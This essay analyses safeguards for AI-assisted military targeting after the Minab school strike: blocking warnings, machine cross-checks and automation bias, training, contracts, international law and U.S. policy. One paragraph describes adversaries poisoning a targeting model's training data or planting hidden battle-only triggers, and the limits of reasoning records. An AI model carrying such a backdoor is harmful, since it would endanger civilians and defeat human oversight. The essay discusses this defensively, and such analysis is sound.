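Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly set aside alerts that were already "embedded within the Pentagon's target-development platform", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings existed, so the problem was that people could ignore them.

A blocking warning would keep a target from going to approval until a named person had answered it. If the warning concerned an old record, that person would enter the date of the newest image they had examined and what the building now appeared to be. A commander could override the block, but would have to sign for the override and give a reason.

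Hospitals have more experience with automated decision support than armies do. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of computer alerts about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering two drugs that are risky together. Doctors gave up the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent under the usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

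Both results matter for targeting. Blocking an action changes what people do far more than showing them a message does, even when they were right to go ahead. A form about the age of a database entry should therefore not delay a decision about a launcher that is about to fire.

An army could limit the block to the sites where it is most useful. In the invented list of 1,000 seven-year-old records, 100 sites on the edges of towns accounted for 56 of the 117 or so wrong records. If each block took half an hour of work, blocking only those 100 would take 50 hours, or about four people for one 12-hour shift. Blocking all 1,000 would take ten times as long and would probably teach staff to type whatever cleared the form.

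Someone also needs to read the answers. If commanders can enter "expediency" 200 times without anyone asking about it, the block only adds a click. Sending a weekly count of overrides to a higher headquarters would take very little effort and make such a pattern easy to notice.

### Maven's second check

Palantir has since built a different kind of safeguard into Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new function rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for "factors that would disqualify a target" and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said in the Los Angeles Times report that it has already caught some anomalies.

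That is encouraging, but the number of errors caught doesn't show how reliable the function is without the number missed. Testers could estimate the miss rate by planting 50 records they know to be wrong. If the function flagged all 50, its miss rate on that kind of error would probably be below 6 percent, by the rule of three.

If the function compares an old entry only with the reports used to create it, it will find no discrepancy. It could have caught the Minab error by checking the entry against recent imagery, Iranian business listings or the analyst's 2019 note. But at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nobody has said publicly whether the new function can search them.

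The other uncertainty is how people respond. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will check less if they believe that the software "already cross-checks everything". A new check gives them a better reason to believe it. Suppose that a list contains 130 wrong records:

| Situation | Share that people catch | Share of the rest that the software catches | Wrong records left |
|---|---|---|---|
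| No second check | 60% | None | 52 |
| Second check, people as careful as before | 60% | 50% | 26 |
| Second check, people less careful | 20% | 50% | 52 |
| Second check that only rereads old data, people less careful | 20% | 10% | 94 |

In the second row, the new function halves the number of errors. In the third, people have relaxed just enough to cancel the benefit, and in the last, the list is much worse than it was without the function. These shares are invented, and nobody has published real ones for Maven. The example shows that a machine check can perform its own task well and still add no safety.

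Simple rules could protect the benefit. Analysts could record their own finding before they see the software's. The display could list which sources the software searched, with dates, in place of a green tick. Staff could also treat the absence of a flag as no evidence about sources the software didn't search. The first rule has the biggest drawback, because it gives up the time that a machine check might otherwise save.

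The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine expects that AI "may quickly compare collected target data from multiple platforms" to corroborate it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026. Such a comparison can corroborate the data only if the platforms don't all hold copies of the same old record.

### Training, skill and independent reviewers

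Officers need to know how to recognise the system's errors in order to catch them. Useful training would show them actual mistakes, such as irrigation trucks labelled as launchers, and have them practise on a mix of correct and incorrect findings. Officers who learn only how to operate the software must depend on it to correct its own errors.

Skill also fades without use. According to The Decoder, Project Maven's founding director, Jack Shanahan, said that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. That decline began well before the current software. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Analysts could likewise work one day a month without the detector. They would process fewer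 images that day, but their results would also show how much the detector was helping.

Independent reviewers guard against mistakes that everyone in the main process shares. The Pentagon had such reviewers in its civilian harm teams before it cut them. It also has an optional procedure, target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it before attacking Iran.

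If commanders would never skip a check anyway, making it compulsory for fixed sites should add little to their work, and there would be a record of who did it. A short list could make the agency that maintains a record responsible for checking its age, a target analyst for the building's present use, the civilian harm team for nearby civilians, and a technical officer in the unit for the conditions in which the software was tested. Without such a list, each of them can reasonably assume that someone else has checked.

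Investigators need a similar rule for after an incident. In commercial aviation, authorities can ground an aircraft type after a crash. Hudson points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after AI-assisted targeting does grave harm to civilians. Stopping a whole platform during a war could also lead to deaths, so a pause might apply only to the suspect part, such as strikes based on records from one database.

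### Contracts that match what users expect

Palantir and some Central Command staff had different ideas of what Maven checked. A contract could reduce the risk of such misunderstandings by including a one-page list, in ordinary language, of the checks the software performs and those it leaves to people. The army could then use an inexpensive questionnaire to ask a sample of users what they think the software does. If 30 of 100 believe it looks for stale records when it doesn't, the army has found a dangerous misunderstanding.

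If the company had to guarantee the accuracy of government data, it would want access to the data and would charge for the risk. It may make more sense for the government to keep responsibility for accuracy and for the company to guarantee that Maven always displays the date the data was last checked.

Contracts also determine who can test these systems. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because its contracts don't secure the rights. Lacking those rights could also make it harder to retrain a detector on the trucks it got wrong.

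### Where RAND, CSET and IAPS differ

Three research organisations have proposed safeguards for this kind of software. All three want people to understand its limits, but their proposals address different failures and assign the work to different people.

| | RAND | CSET | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Poor data, badly chosen tools and fading skills | Use of a system outside the setting it suits | Sabotage, unreliable AI models and weak accountability |
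| Who should act | Air Force and Space Force organisations | Commanders and their units | Pentagon policymakers and buyers |
| Training | Datasets that help analysts practise and keep their skills | Exams for operators in lethal operations, and regular certification of units | Training for operators, commanders and technical staff |
| Records | Risk assessments for proposed tools | A Responsible AI officer who documents incidents | Logs, reasoning traces and one accountable person for each engagement |

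Their advice conflicts most over how much to ask of users. Warren and colleagues at RAND want tools that fit existing work and need little training support. CSET wants exams and repeated certification, which would be a heavy burden if applied to all of Maven's more than 100,000 users. But CSET limits the exams to people involved in lethal operations, so the two positions are compatible if armies can identify those people. That may be difficult on a platform where the same screen is used for logistics and targeting.

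CSET and IAPS also disagree about how much to leave to commanders. CSET would let commanders decide when and where to authorise a system, since they know the circumstances. IAPS would write more of the rules into Pentagon policy, including a careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. If three people each spent ten minutes on every one of 1,000 targets, the review would take 500 person-hours. Relying on commanders' discretion requires less staff time, but at Minab the pressure to hurry came from above, and a commander under that pressure is not well placed to decide whether to slow down.

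Only IAPS gives sabotage a central place. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data or plant a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only in battle. Ordinary trials would probably miss such a trigger because nothing in them would set it off. IAPS calls for research on finding these attacks and for human-readable records of the model's reasoning. These records help investigators only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which developers can't yet guarantee.

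RAND's advice to attach the right metadata to every dataset may be the most useful for a case like Minab, if the metadata includes the date when someone last checked the data. None of the three sources lists a warning that blocks approval among its main recommendations.

### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. These duties fall on people, and a commander can't pass them to a program or a supplier.

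Like the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2005 study of customary law, concluded that the duty to verify binds every party to a conflict. The United States does not accept all of that study but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The UN mission on Iran found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the school in Minab, so the dispute is mainly about what the duty required that weekend.

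Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The definition sets no minimum number of minutes or sources. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering target intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means.

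That last requirement becomes more demanding as software improves. Suppose a program can compare 1,000 target records with public maps and business listings in three hours, and flags 50 of them. Reviewing those 50 for half an hour each takes 25 hours, or about two people for a day. A staff that could not have searched 1,000 sites by hand would find it hard to argue that such a check was impracticable. Targeting experts have proposed an automated check against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing the anomalies.

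A public listing can be wrong, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list. A strict standard might also discourage an army from buying a checking tool, if owning one creates a duty to use it. The committee's wording partly reduces this risk, because a commander who must set up an effective system can't escape the duty by choosing a poor one.

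An army that uses software to find more targets has less time to check each one, and may then say that longer checks weren't feasible. That argument is convincing if the enemy set the pace, for example by launching missiles, but much less so if the attacker chose the day and the number of targets. It is least convincing when those targets are buildings, which don't move.

### How far existing policy reaches

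The main American policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires reviews to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". IAPS points out that the directive does not extend to decision support systems. Whether it covers target identification can therefore depend on whether the software is part of the weapon. The directive can apply when a missile launcher's own software identifies a truck and presents it to the operator, but it generally doesn't when software at headquarters identifies the truck and an officer passes the target on, even though a misidentification would endanger the driver in both cases.

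President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It was meant in part to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, responded with a letter that asked, among other things, about harm from AI decision support systems' targeting recommendations. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in August. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have announced a replacement by early December.

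Targeting doctrine calls for positive identification, an estimate of collateral damage and a legal review before a strike, whether or not software found the target. The April 2026 revision also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, but it describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. NDTV reports that the revision calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon has not released the document to the public.

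The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative endorsed by more than 50 states, covers decision support because it applies to military AI in general. Under the declaration, states should test systems for well-defined uses throughout their working lives and train users to avoid automation bias. These are many of the right requirements, but the declaration is not binding and provides for no inspections or penalties.

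The UN talks in Geneva are more legally ambitious but cover a narrower subject. On 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Most states favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

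Even a binding treaty might leave Maven, Gospel and Lavender largely unaffected. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the talks concern autonomous weapons, and in these three systems a person approves the strike. A government could also keep a weapon out of the treaty by adding a person who approves every strike in two seconds. To prevent that, negotiators would have to define real approval, and that definition could also be useful for decision support.

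### Whether care puts an army at a disadvantage

One objection to these requirements is that an enemy may skip them, and an army that waits for a form while the other side fires could lose people and perhaps the war. US officials regard Maven's speed in choosing targets as a combat advantage that kept Iran from rebuilding its forces between strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The revised doctrine suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may even require completely autonomous systems.

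Schmidt and Guertin reply that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on tools whose limits they don't know. The special operators who disconnected Maven in Somalia showed this kind of hesitation. But Maven's number of users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, after the cuts to the test office, so distrust is evidently not slowing adoption now. The argument works better as a warning that distrust may slow adoption after a conspicuous failure.

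Most of these requirements take time only before the war. Testing, training, dated records and clear contracts do not delay a commander who has ten minutes to decide, and they may save some of that time. Only reviews and blocking warnings cause delay during the fighting, and an army can focus those on strikes against buildings.

Careless strikes also waste the attacker's money and weapons. If 130 of 1,000 records are wrong and the army fires two cruise missiles at each site, at around $2 million per missile, it spends about $520 million on places that may no longer matter. The missiles take months to replace.

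The army is still at some disadvantage, because an enemy that learns that sites near towns get an extra half-hour of checking has a reason to move its headquarters there. The army could respond by checking those sites first and repeating the check often, which takes more analysts, or it could accept that some targets will escape. Even if the enemy has dropped its precautions, the law requires the army to keep its own.
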